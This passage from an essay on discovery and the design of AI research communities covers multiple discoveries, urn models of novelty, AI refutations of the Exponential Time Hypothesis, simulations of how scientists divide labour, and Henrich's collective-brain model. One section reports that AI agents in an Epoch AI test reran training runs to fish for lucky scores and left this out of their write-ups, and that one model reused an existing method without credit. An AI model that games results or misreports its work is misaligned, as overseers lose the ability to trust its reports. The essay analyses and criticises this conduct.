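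In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson argue that Lemley has the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others. Lemley rejects the criticism in *Lemley Responds* (2011). The light bulb shows why such disputes are hard to settle. Many people had made a carbon filament glow before Edison did, but his lamp used a thin filament of high electrical resistance, which let a power station run many lamps through affordable copper wire. Whether his lamp was an improvement or the invention depends on how narrowly one defines the invention, and narrower definitions always produce fewer multiples. A community's designer should choose the definition before counting, as with the components in an activity statistic.

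Some discoveries also seem to have been true singletons, made only once. Written Description (2011), a blog on patent law, mentions penicillin and the photocopier as the apparent exceptions in Lemley's study. Lemley argues that true singletons often come from an accident or a failed experiment rather than a deliberate search. That fits penicillin, which began with a contaminated dish, but not the photocopier. Chester Carlson set out to make a copying machine and succeeded in 1938. More than twenty companies then turned him down. The knowledge he used was public, but few others thought the problem was worth working on.

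The date of a discovery can depend on its discoverer even if someone else would eventually have made it. Cavendish found what is now Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and three botanists rediscovered them around 1900. Both count as multiple discoveries on a generous definition, but the gap was 46 years in the first case and 34 in the second. For a community with a budget and a deadline, a delay that long may be as bad as never getting the discovery at all.

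### The adjacent possible

Real discoveries make others possible, whereas Price's apples are all on the tree from the start. Nobody could have invented the telephone in 1700, however many people had tried. The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things that can be made in one step from what already exists. In chemistry, it contains every molecule that a single reaction could produce from the molecules now present. Each new molecule can react with the others, so the set grows as new molecules form. *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended?* (Witkowski and Ikegami, 2019) cites Kauffman's suggestion that a biosphere may maximise the rate at which it explores its adjacent possible.

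The set can grow so fast because each new part can pair with every existing one. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. The idea also explains why independent discoveries of the same thing cluster in time. The same next steps become available at once to everyone who works with the same parts.

In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2014), Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto, Vito Servedio and Steven Strogatz turned this idea into a model. An urn starts with N₀ balls, each of a different colour, and each draw has up to three steps:

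1. Take a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Add ρ more balls of that colour.
3. If the colour had never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each in a colour that the urn has never held.

ρ stands for reinforcement, the tendency to return to what is familiar, and ν stands for how many further possibilities each novelty opens. Suppose the urn starts with five balls, ρ is 4 and ν is 2. The first draw is red. The urn gains four red balls and three balls in new colours, and now holds 12 balls, 7 of them in colours that nobody has drawn, so the chance of a novelty on the next draw is 7/12. If red comes up again, the urn gains only four more red balls, and the chance falls to 7/16.

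After t draws that have produced D different colours, the urn holds N₀ + ρt + (ν + 1)D balls. Of these, N₀ + νD have colours still to be drawn, and dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the next draw is new. In the long run the outcome depends on the ratio of ν to ρ:

- If ν is smaller than ρ, D grows as t raised to the power ν/ρ. With ν = 2 and ρ = 4 the power is one half, so it takes four times as many draws to double the number of colours.
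- If the two are equal, D grows slightly more slowly than in proportion to t.
- If ν is larger than ρ, D grows in proportion to t, and a fixed share of draws, (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1), stays new forever. With ν = 4 and ρ = 2 that share is 40 per cent.

Tria and her colleagues found that novelties appeared at a slowing rate in the words of books, edits to Wikipedia, people's choices of music online and the tags they put on web pages. They also found that novelties come in clusters, as expected if one novelty makes others possible. New colours never stop appearing in the urn model with slowing growth, but Bedau and colleagues would not class its diversity as unbounded, because they require growth at least in proportion to time.

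The urn keeps producing novelty through random draws, without any explorer or goal. But the model assumes its most important ingredient, which is that every novelty opens up ν + 1 more. Real discoveries can be dead ends. Colours also have no content, so a trivial variation counts as much as a new science, and seeing one colour doesn't help an observer predict the next. The model is most useful for diagnosing a slowdown. If new methods become rarer as output grows, a community may be returning too often to familiar ones (ρ is too high), or each new method may be opening up too few others (ν is too low). Easier copying raises ρ, and only discoveries that others can build on raise ν.

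### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI systems had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is some constant c above zero for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) time, so that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth.

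Both companies' papers give an algorithm whose running time is 2 raised to an exponent of order n × log log n / √(log n). The ratio of that exponent to n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c, however small. Both models found their algorithms on October 16, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). This is an exceptionally clean multiple by the standards of Ogburn and Thomas's list, because the two papers prove the same theorem with the same bound, whereas the steamboats on that list differed from one another.

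The simpler proofs that followed are not multiples in the same sense, because the people who found them already knew that the hypothesis was false and could read how to show it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another a month later. These proofs are better evidence of an expanding adjacent possible. So is a faster way to simulate certain theoretical computers, which Fortnow says Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed within two days of the announcement.

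Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. Anthropic's model produced the core algorithm in 14 million tokens of output, with no human input. There is no sign that either system copied the other. But both companies train their models on largely the same public text, with similar methods, and language models tend to produce similar ideas. Both systems could also draw on the same specialist literature. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including a 2024 result on tensors and set cover and a conference paper from 2026. If the proof needed ideas that recent, it could not have been found much earlier, and any strong enough system that had read the same papers could have found it. That would also make the shared date less surprising.

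Two discoveries in July 2026 were even less independent. Hall (2026) reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* on two papers about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to stop anyone from splitting a coded message into two usable copies. The graduate student Seyoon Ragavan and the professor Amit Sahai had heard the same open question at the same institute that month. Ragavan gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and redirected the model every two hours. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth used the same model inside a separate system that proposes and criticises solutions. The groups submitted their papers three hours apart, and both credited the model with the core ideas. If either group had not worked on the problem, the other would still have found the result. Without the model, the result might not have been found, as Ragavan had tried the problem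 without success a couple of years earlier.

When AI systems share training, a high rate of multiples (discoveries made separately by more than one system) may be a symptom of redundancy. Suppose two systems each have a 10 per cent chance of solving any given problem. If their successes are unrelated, 1 per cent of problems are solved by both and 19 per cent by at least one. If they always succeed on the same problems, both figures are 10 per cent. The second pair produces ten times as many multiples but about half as many discoveries.

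Whether the October refutations count as independent depends on the claim they are meant to support. They can show that neither system was indispensable as long as neither copied the other, and there is good evidence that neither did. Showing that any capable community was bound to make the discovery would require systems that differed in what they had read and how they had learned, and these two hardly differed. The case is even weaker evidence about explorers, because people had posed the question 27 years earlier. Its importance was also already known, since Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger one. A bounded tool could have done the work once someone had assigned it the problem.

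### Repeating a discovery on purpose

The builder of an AI community can rerun a month of its research without one member. Historians cannot do this for a scientist such as Kelvin. A single rerun proves little, because the outcome varies by chance. If a result appears in eight of ten runs with the member and in seven of ten without it, the member added little. If the result never appears without the member, the discovery probably depended on that member, at least in that community. The models' training data must end before the original discovery, or the models may reproduce the answer from that data.

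Separate runs also give a rough estimate of how much the community is missing. Ecologists estimate the number of species they have not seen by squaring the number they saw once and dividing by twice the number they saw twice. For Price's apples, this gives 368² / (2 × 184) = 368, the correct number. But when half the apples are neglected, as in the example with means of 1.8 and 0.2, it gives about 188, although the true number is 492. The estimate is a minimum, and it is least accurate when all the runs favour the same problems. Runs that use models from different developers, with different reading lists, should find some of the neglected problems.

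If people supply the question each time, these reruns test only who can answer it. To test for explorers, the builder would have to withhold the question. The builder could train a model on nothing later than 1998, give it the computer science of that time, and see whether it ever proposes anything like the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

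## How much purpose each member needs

Proposing a good hypothesis takes more purpose than testing one, and a research community has plenty of work that takes less purpose than either. Its possible members form a rough scale, according to how much of the direction they supply themselves:

| Level | What the member does | What such members have been enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Makes changes without regard to their results | Biological evolution, given huge numbers and a very long time |
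| Local improvement | Makes a change and keeps it if the result is better | Better designs for a fixed task |
| Following | Moves towards the best work that others have done nearby | Filling in the details around a known success |
| Avoiding | Tries what others have not tried | Wider coverage of an existing field |
| Setting questions | Chooses what to work on and keeps at it | Human science, alongside members of every other kind |

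A bounded tool could do any of the first four, because a program can carry out each one as a fixed rule. Only setting questions requires an explorer. The order is not strict, because a member that avoids other people's work has no more of an aim than one that follows it. But the scale separates having an aim, which someone else can supply by instruction, from choosing one.

### Blind variation

Campbell's scheme of variation, selection and retention starts at the bottom of this scale. In 1960 he argued that creative thought depends on "blind" variation, in which people produce ideas without knowing beforehand whether they will work. Blind variation need not be random. A radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind because its direction does not depend on where the aircraft are.

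Blind variation can be enough, as in evolution, where mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs. Good rules can also make up for members' lack of purpose, as in simulated markets that work well even though the traders bid at random. But blind variation is slow. In Lenski's experiment, bacteria took a long time to evolve the ability to feed on citrate.

Psychologists have argued for more than sixty years about whether human inventors also vary blindly. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blames the deadlock on undefined terms and describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the person will think of the idea straight away is p, its eventual usefulness is u, and the person's prior knowledge of that usefulness is v. Then:

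Creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Sightedness = p × u × v

A routine solution that works might have p = 0.9, u = 1 and v = 0.9, which gives it a creativity of 0.01 and a sightedness of 0.81. A long shot that works, with p = 0.1, u = 1 and v = 0.1, has a creativity of 0.81 and a sightedness of 0.01. A long shot that fails has u = 0 and scores zero on both. Highly creative ideas are always largely blind by definition, because p and v raise sightedness and lower creativity. But many blind ideas are useless, so someone has to test them. The formulas make Campbell's claim clearer, but they are not evidence that inventors work this way.

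Simonton found that Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* did not get steadily closer to the finished painting, which is what one would expect if Picasso was trying things without knowing which would work. Gabora replies that each sketch changed the standard by which Picasso judged the next one, so the sketches were never a set of rival candidates. The objection matters for a community of bounded tools because a selector there may score a whole batch of results against one standard, whereas an artist or scientist who works alone can revise the standard after each attempt.

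Inventors also know a great deal before they start, so their search seems not to be blind. *The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Campbell in attributing this knowledge to earlier trial and error. On this account, a language model that suggests a sensible experiment is drawing on trials that other people made and wrote down. This explanation makes the theory almost impossible to refute, but it does point to a practical limit. Inherited knowledge helps least where nobody has tried anything yet, which is where a research community most needs new ideas.

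### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Someone who improves a design by small steps needs a goal and a way to measure progress, but may not need to know why the changes work. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment on this, using a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. The wheel has four spokes, each with a weight that can sit in any of twelve positions, so there are 20,736 possible wheels. A wheel speeds up more easily if its weights are close to the axle, and it starts better if its centre of mass begins high.

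The experimenters arranged French university students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first student in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and how fast they had gone. The students earned more if their own wheels were fast and if the next student's were too. Each student then took a ten-question test on which wheels would be faster.

On the final attempt, the average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reaches about 154. The test scores did not rise, averaging 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

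In 14 further chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 theories that students inherited, only 6 covered both the spread of the weights and the centre of mass, and 18 covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about just one of these factors understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they mostly built wheels that fitted the theory. A community that shares explanations as well as results may therefore try fewer things.

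Critics replied that reasoning had guided the students' changes. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), the students knew basic physics from school and could form ideas about how the wheel worked. Derex and his colleagues had themselves noticed that the students favoured some of the more promising designs rather than searching at random. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* credits causal reasoning with helping beginners plan and build baskets in another experiment.

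A later experiment removed the causal structure from the task, so reasoning about causes could no longer help, but performance still improved from one generation to the next. Where people could reason about causes, they improved faster at first, but the advantage shrank over time. This fits the conclusion of *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) that selective copying of successful solutions is enough for cumulative improvement. Understanding is more useful when circumstances change. In an example adapted from *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, a toolmaker who runs out of the usual material needs to know why the old technique worked in order to choose a substitute.

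The students got accurate feedback after every attempt, and someone else had chosen the problem. None of them could decide to build a sledge instead, and a chain that reached 154 metres an hour could not have improved any further. But the chains do show that a search can continue without any one member persisting, since each student left after five attempts and the search went on for 25.

AI systems already do similar work. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants improve on the current record. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* (2026) reports that four recent improvements involved AI systems, but credits people with deeper changes such as Muon, a new rule for updating the model's parameters that cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Muon dates from October 2024, when AI systems were much weaker, so the contrast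 is only mild evidence that bounded tools cannot make such changes.

### Followers and mavericks

Members can also use one another's results to decide where to look. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, compared ways of doing this in a simulation. Their "landscape" is a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach to a research topic, meaning a combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory, and neighbouring squares are similar approaches. Each approach also has a significance, which is zero across most of the grid but rises to a peak on each of two hills. Simulated scientists start at random on the flat ground, discover a square's significance by visiting it, and follow one of three rules:

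- Controls ignore everyone else. They keep going while significance rises, and turn back and pick a new direction when it falls.
- Followers look for a neighbouring square that someone has already visited and that is more significant than their own. If there is none, they try an unvisited one.
- Mavericks prefer neighbouring squares that nobody has visited, and turn back if significance falls.

Mavericks appeared to do far better than the others. Ten of them found both peaks in 99 per cent of runs, after 80 steps on average, while ten followers never found both. When Weisberg and Muldoon added 10 mavericks to 400 followers, the community explored 28 per cent of the significant approaches, up from 17 per cent. They concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks.

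These results depended largely on programming errors, which Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found in the original code. One line tested for "greater than or equal to" where the rule required "greater than". A follower alone on flat ground would take a step, find that the square it had just left was equally good, and move back and forth forever. Controls on flat ground stood still 98 per cent of the time. Alexander and colleagues corrected the rules and added a "swarm", whose members turn away from anyone too close and occasionally guess the direction of a peak. Groups of 100 then performed as follows:

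| Rule | Median steps to find both peaks | Significant approaches explored after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 41 | 74% |
| Followers | 52 | 23% |
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% |
| Swarm | 37 | 99% |

Controls, which ignore one another, now found the peaks sooner than mavericks and explored twice as much. Mavericks also no longer stimulated followers to explore. A hundred followers explored 23 per cent of the significant approaches by themselves and 21 per cent with 50 mavericks present. The mavericks had seemed to help because they freed followers that should never have been stuck. The swarm's 99 per cent can't be fairly compared with the other agents' results, since they stop at a peak and the swarm keeps moving, but its speed in finding the peaks can be.

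Alexander and colleagues also tested even simpler agents, which walked in straight lines and ignored significance. Groups of ten found both peaks in 4,988 of 5,000 runs, although the median time was 1,430 steps.

Smooth hills also make it easier to learn from others. In another model, Alexander and colleagues gave each scientist up to 96 beliefs and made each belief's value depend on the scientist's other beliefs. When these dependencies were arbitrary, copying a change that had helped someone else made no real difference to how well the scientists did. When they followed a regular pattern, copying could cut the average search from 995 steps to 253. A laboratory can also gain little from copying a method that works well elsewhere if the method relies on instruments or theories the laboratory does not use.

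Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, objects that followers often duplicate work, which real scientists have little reason to do. In Thoma's model, everyone looks for unvisited approaches. "Extractors" stay as close as they can to the best result others have found nearby. "Explorers" follow a fixed rule to keep away from other people's work and do not set questions, so "scouts" is a clearer name for them.

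The best mix of scouts and extractors depended on how far the agents could see and move. If they could reach only neighbouring squares, groups of 40 scouts did best for most of the run, because the scouts' trails blocked the extractors' movement. With a range of ten squares, mixed groups did better. After 150 rounds, a group with 40 per cent scouts had found 93 per cent of the total significance, compared with 85 per cent for extractors alone and 58 per cent for scouts alone. If everyone could see and reach the whole grid, all the groups did worse in the long run, because the extractors crowded around one hill and abandoned the other. *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2014) concludes that dividing the work helps only if scientists are flexible enough and know enough about work unlike their own.

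In the mixed groups with a longer range, scouts usually found less per move than extractors. Thoma suggests that people may need an extra reward for novelty before they become scouts, whereas the designer of an AI community can assign the role. But a selector that removes the members with the lowest individual scores would remove the scouts, and the group would do worse.

Bounded tools could follow any of these rules. A designer can give an agent a list of what others have tried and tell it to try something else. But the grid contains every possible approach from the start, and visitors measure an approach's significance immediately and without error. If visitors could make mistakes, mavericks might avoid a peak for a long time because someone had once misjudged it. The models are therefore good evidence that simple members can cover an existing field, but they leave out how a field acquires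 new questions and produce only what Taylor calls exploratory novelty.

### Asking AI agents to invent a training method

Research requires an agent to choose an approach and persist through failed experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises tests by the research group Epoch AI of whether single AI agents could do this. Each agent had to invent a better method of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

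On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over the starting method, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements outside the task, which lowered the figure to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. The full report, Owen (2026), gives Fable 5's figure as 2 per cent, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

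Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", or saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. In choosing among their own results, the agents selected for luck. An explorer that decides which of its results other people see could do the same, so a community that gives its members more freedom also needs to check their records more closely.

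Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several poor results. Neither fully solved the task, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. The earlier failures therefore may not have come only from a lack of ideas or purpose.

A separate test gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) names creativity and judgment among the agents' current limitations.

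Epoch AI supplied the question and the scoring, compared the agents with a single human invention, and had each agent work alone, so the result is weak evidence about what a community of such agents could do. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found that same month, also began with a question people had supplied. Feedback may partly explain the difference in results. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but a training score varies by chance, and an agent can mistake luck for progress or present it as progress.

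### Local goals without an overall goal

Science has no overall goal, but scientists may still need goals of their own. They want to explain a particular anomaly, finish a thesis or publish before a rival. Scientists have always had such goals, so the history of science cannot show what would happen without them.

Evolution is better evidence that members need no purpose, because mutations have no aim. But the organisms that carry the mutations seek food and mates, and evolution had billions of years to work. The wheel experiment is also inconclusive. The students understood little about the wheel, but they had a goal because the experimenters paid them for speed. Of the simulated scientists, only the straight-line walkers ignored significance, and they walked over the peaks without stopping.

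In the wheel experiment, people pursued a goal they had not set themselves. Bounded tools can do the same as long as someone keeps giving them questions. It is still unclear whether a community could also produce the questions without an explorer. One tool might list the unproved assumptions that many results rely on, another might suggest how each could fail, and a selector might choose which suggestions to pursue. The community would then be setting its own questions, even though each tool would only do its assigned task and stop.

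The builder could compare this arrangement with a single agent that is free to choose its own questions, using the same model for both, trained only on material from 1998 or earlier. If the tools proposed something as fruitful as the Exponential Time Hypothesis about as often as the free agent did, the community could manage without AI explorers for that kind of question. If the tools produced only variations on problems that computer scientists had already posed, while the free agent did better, the community would need AI explorers. If both failed, people would still have to supply the questions.

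## How many contributors are needed, and how well they must learn from one another

In the wheel experiment, each student could learn from only one predecessor. Outside the laboratory, people can usually choose whom to learn from, and the more teachers they can choose from, the more likely it is that at least one is very good. Over many generations, people copy earlier skills, improve a few of them and pass them on, until a society can do things that none of its members could have worked out alone. Anthropologists call this cumulative cultural evolution.

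Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that innovation depends mainly on how many people learn from one another and how well. They call a society's network of learners its collective brain, and argue that innovation needs no particular genius, just as a thought needs no particular neuron. New ideas arise through lucky accidents, new combinations of existing ideas, and small improvements. Even recognising a useful accident depends on what people have learned from others. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanised rubber when some rubber touched a hot stove, and he saw its value because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems.

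Muthukrishna and Henrich identify three things that speed up innovation:

- Sociality is the number of people and how well connected they are.
- Transmission fidelity is how accurately learners copy. Teaching, writing and simpler methods all raise it.
- Transmission variance is how much learners' results differ. Most departures from the original are mistakes, but if learners can tell who is successful, they can copy the few that are improvements.

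*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* broadens the third lever to the diversity of a society's cultural traits. Of the three levers, fidelity may have been the hardest for evolution to achieve. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, species whose members already learned from one another evolved cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions only when fidelity exceeded 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect copying. Species that began with little social learning needed fidelity close to 1.

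### The arithmetic of copying the best

The three levers come from a model in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). The model follows N learners, each with some level of skill at a task such as making fishing nets. Everyone in each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

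Two numbers describe the copying. The typical learner falls short of the teacher by α, and β measures how widely the learners' results spread. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Because of that tail, the average learner does better than the typical one, by 0.577β. The change in average skill then follows in three steps:

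1. In a group of N people, the most skilled person is expected to exceed the group's average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. Learners who copy that person end up, on average, α − 0.577β below the person's level.
3. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

Change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves if the result is positive and decays if it is negative. The result is zero when the population is N* = e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, N* is e^6.423, or about 616 people. At that ratio, with β equal to 1 point of skill, 1,000 learners gain about 0.5 points per generation and 300 learners lose about 0.7.

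| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 19 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 14 | 675,000 |

Increasing the population helps less than reducing the copying loss or widening the spread of learners' results. Doubling the population adds the same 0.69β per generation whether it starts from 100 people or a million. Either halving the copying loss or doubling the spread cuts the threshold from 616 people to 19, while halving the spread raises it to 675,000. A wider spread also produces more bad nets, but these do no lasting harm in the model because nobody copies them.

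### The dispute over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the technology of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, spear-throwers and boomerangs. Tasmanians had made bone tools for at least 14,000 years, but these vanished from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Their stone tools, meanwhile, improved slightly.

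The model can account for this mixture, since a fall in N harms skills that are hard to copy but may still leave N above the threshold for easy ones. Henrich calculates from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians that about 800 people would have been learning any given skill. By the formula, 800 learners are enough to maintain a skill with an α/β of 7 but not one with an α/β of 8. But nobody has measured α or β for the Tasmanian tools, so the model shows only that such losses were possible.

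Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the case and the model. They note that bone points are the only tool the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also call Tasmanian canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich calls them crude.

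Losing one simple tool is weak evidence that isolation destroys complex skills. But Henrich had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never invented the missing tools. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder climate and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison still suggests isolation mattered, although it cannot show that copying errors were the reason.

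The second objection is that not everyone copies the best person. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. If people copied only their parents, or only the most common behaviour, a larger population would not become more skilled. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually copy the most skilled as well. Young Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn most skills from a parent but also learn from great elephant hunters. Henrich's original paper had already covered this case. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, and a parent otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the threshold the same, so the objection holds only if p is zero.

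### Counting tools and counting people

If the model is right, larger populations should have more complex technology. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this on ten island societies in the Pacific, where the sea limits contact. They counted the kinds of tool each society used to gather food from the sea, and the parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a baited crab trap has 16. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, with an average of 3.2 parts. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, with an average of 6.6 parts.

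*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports the same pattern across the sample, with exceptions. The Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds of tool, while Yap, with fewer than 5,000, had 43. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five times as many kinds of tool, so extra people brought diminishing returns, as in Henrich's model.

Mark Collard, one of the critics in the Tasmanian dispute, had himself found support for the idea. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools among 40 societies, and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts. But Vaesen and colleagues considered eight studies fair tests because they also looked at other possible causes, and only two of those found an effect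 of population size. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food has predicted complex tools better than population density has, according to *Expanding the causal menu*.

Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies counted the wrong people, because the model's N is the number of people who learn from one another, which can be much larger than a local group. One data set treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. The head counts were also unreliable. The source behind most of the negative results gives 360 people for the North Foothills Yokuts, while another gives 3,900.

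These are good reasons to distrust the negative results, but they also make the hypothesis harder to refute. Its defenders can attribute any small group's complex tools to contact that nobody measured. Modern cities have better records. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that the number of new patents in American cities grows faster than population, roughly as population to the power 1.27, so a city twice the size produces about 2.4 times as many. But larger cities also have more specialists and attract inventors from elsewhere, so more people learning from one another may not be the whole cause.

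### Experiments with groups

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex, Marie-Pauline Beugin, Bernard Godelle and Michel Raymond had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game. The players first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net, which could earn more but was easier to get wrong. They could then see how well the others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and lose the ability to make the net.

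Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that questions about individuals and groups need separate analyses. A larger group can be better at keeping a skill even if its average member does no better, because one person who can still make the net can teach the rest. For a research community that keeps and shares its best results, group performance is usually what matters.

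In an experiment published in 2014, Michael Muthukrishna, Ben Shulman, Vlad Vasilescu and Joseph Henrich tested how the number of available teachers affects skill. In each of ten generations, five people had to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and leave instructions for the next generation. Some participants could learn from all five people in the previous generation and others from only one. With five teachers, skill rose over the generations. By the tenth, the least skilled person with five teachers did better than the most skilled person with one. Participants learned most from the best teacher but also picked up techniques from the next best.

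In a second task, experts taught the first generation to tie climbing knots. Skill then declined faster, and to a lower level, when learners had only one teacher. Both conditions had the same number of people, so the results are more direct evidence that connection matters than that population size does.

Having more people to learn from does not always help. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Nicolas Fay and colleagues had people make paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier planes. Flight distance improved over the generations only when participants saw one plane. Those who saw more had better planes to copy, but they may have had too much to remember. An AI agent that receives a hundred reports could have the same difficulty, so a larger community also needs a way to show its members which results are worth copying.

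### Accumulating without being open-ended

Henrich's model measures skill on a single scale, so a community above its threshold can make better fishing nets forever without ever thinking of a fish farm. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) centers on the same distinction between accumulating improvements and being open-ended. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives counterexamples to researchers' long-held belief that only human culture accumulates. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex, and chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions.

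Morgan and Feldman compared human culture with animal cultures and with other forms of inheritance, such as parents' lasting effects on their young. They concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans, and proposed that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. Whale songs, for example, can become more elaborate, but they remain songs. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* explains that animal cultures affect a few behaviours, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures cover a constantly growing range of activities.

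This is a hypothesis about why humans came to dominate other species, and it does not explain what makes a culture open-ended. If it is right, more members and better copying may speed up a community's progress without widening the range of things it does. Combining ideas is a more promising source of new activities. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models separate populations that develop their own ideas and sometimes exchange migrants, whose ideas can combine with local ones. In that model, small increases in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of ideas, whereas in Henrich's model each doubling of the population adds the same amount of skill. But the model of migrating ideas only counts ideas, and many combinations would be minor variations.

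### Why ten thousand copies may not be ten thousand minds

Henrich's formula assumes that the learners' attempts vary independently. People's attempts are partly independent because people have different teachers, experiences and habits. Ten thousand copies of one AI model start with the same training, so they may all miss the same idea.

AI systems can copy a program or a proof exactly, which is one clear advantage. In that case α is zero, and a small community can keep what it has. But β is also zero, so the formula gives no change, and improvement has to come from members that try something different. Copying losses return when an agent has to understand a method and adapt it to a new problem. If all copies of the agent misunderstand the method in the same way, α is large and β is small. With α/β at 14, even ten thousand learners would lose the skill.

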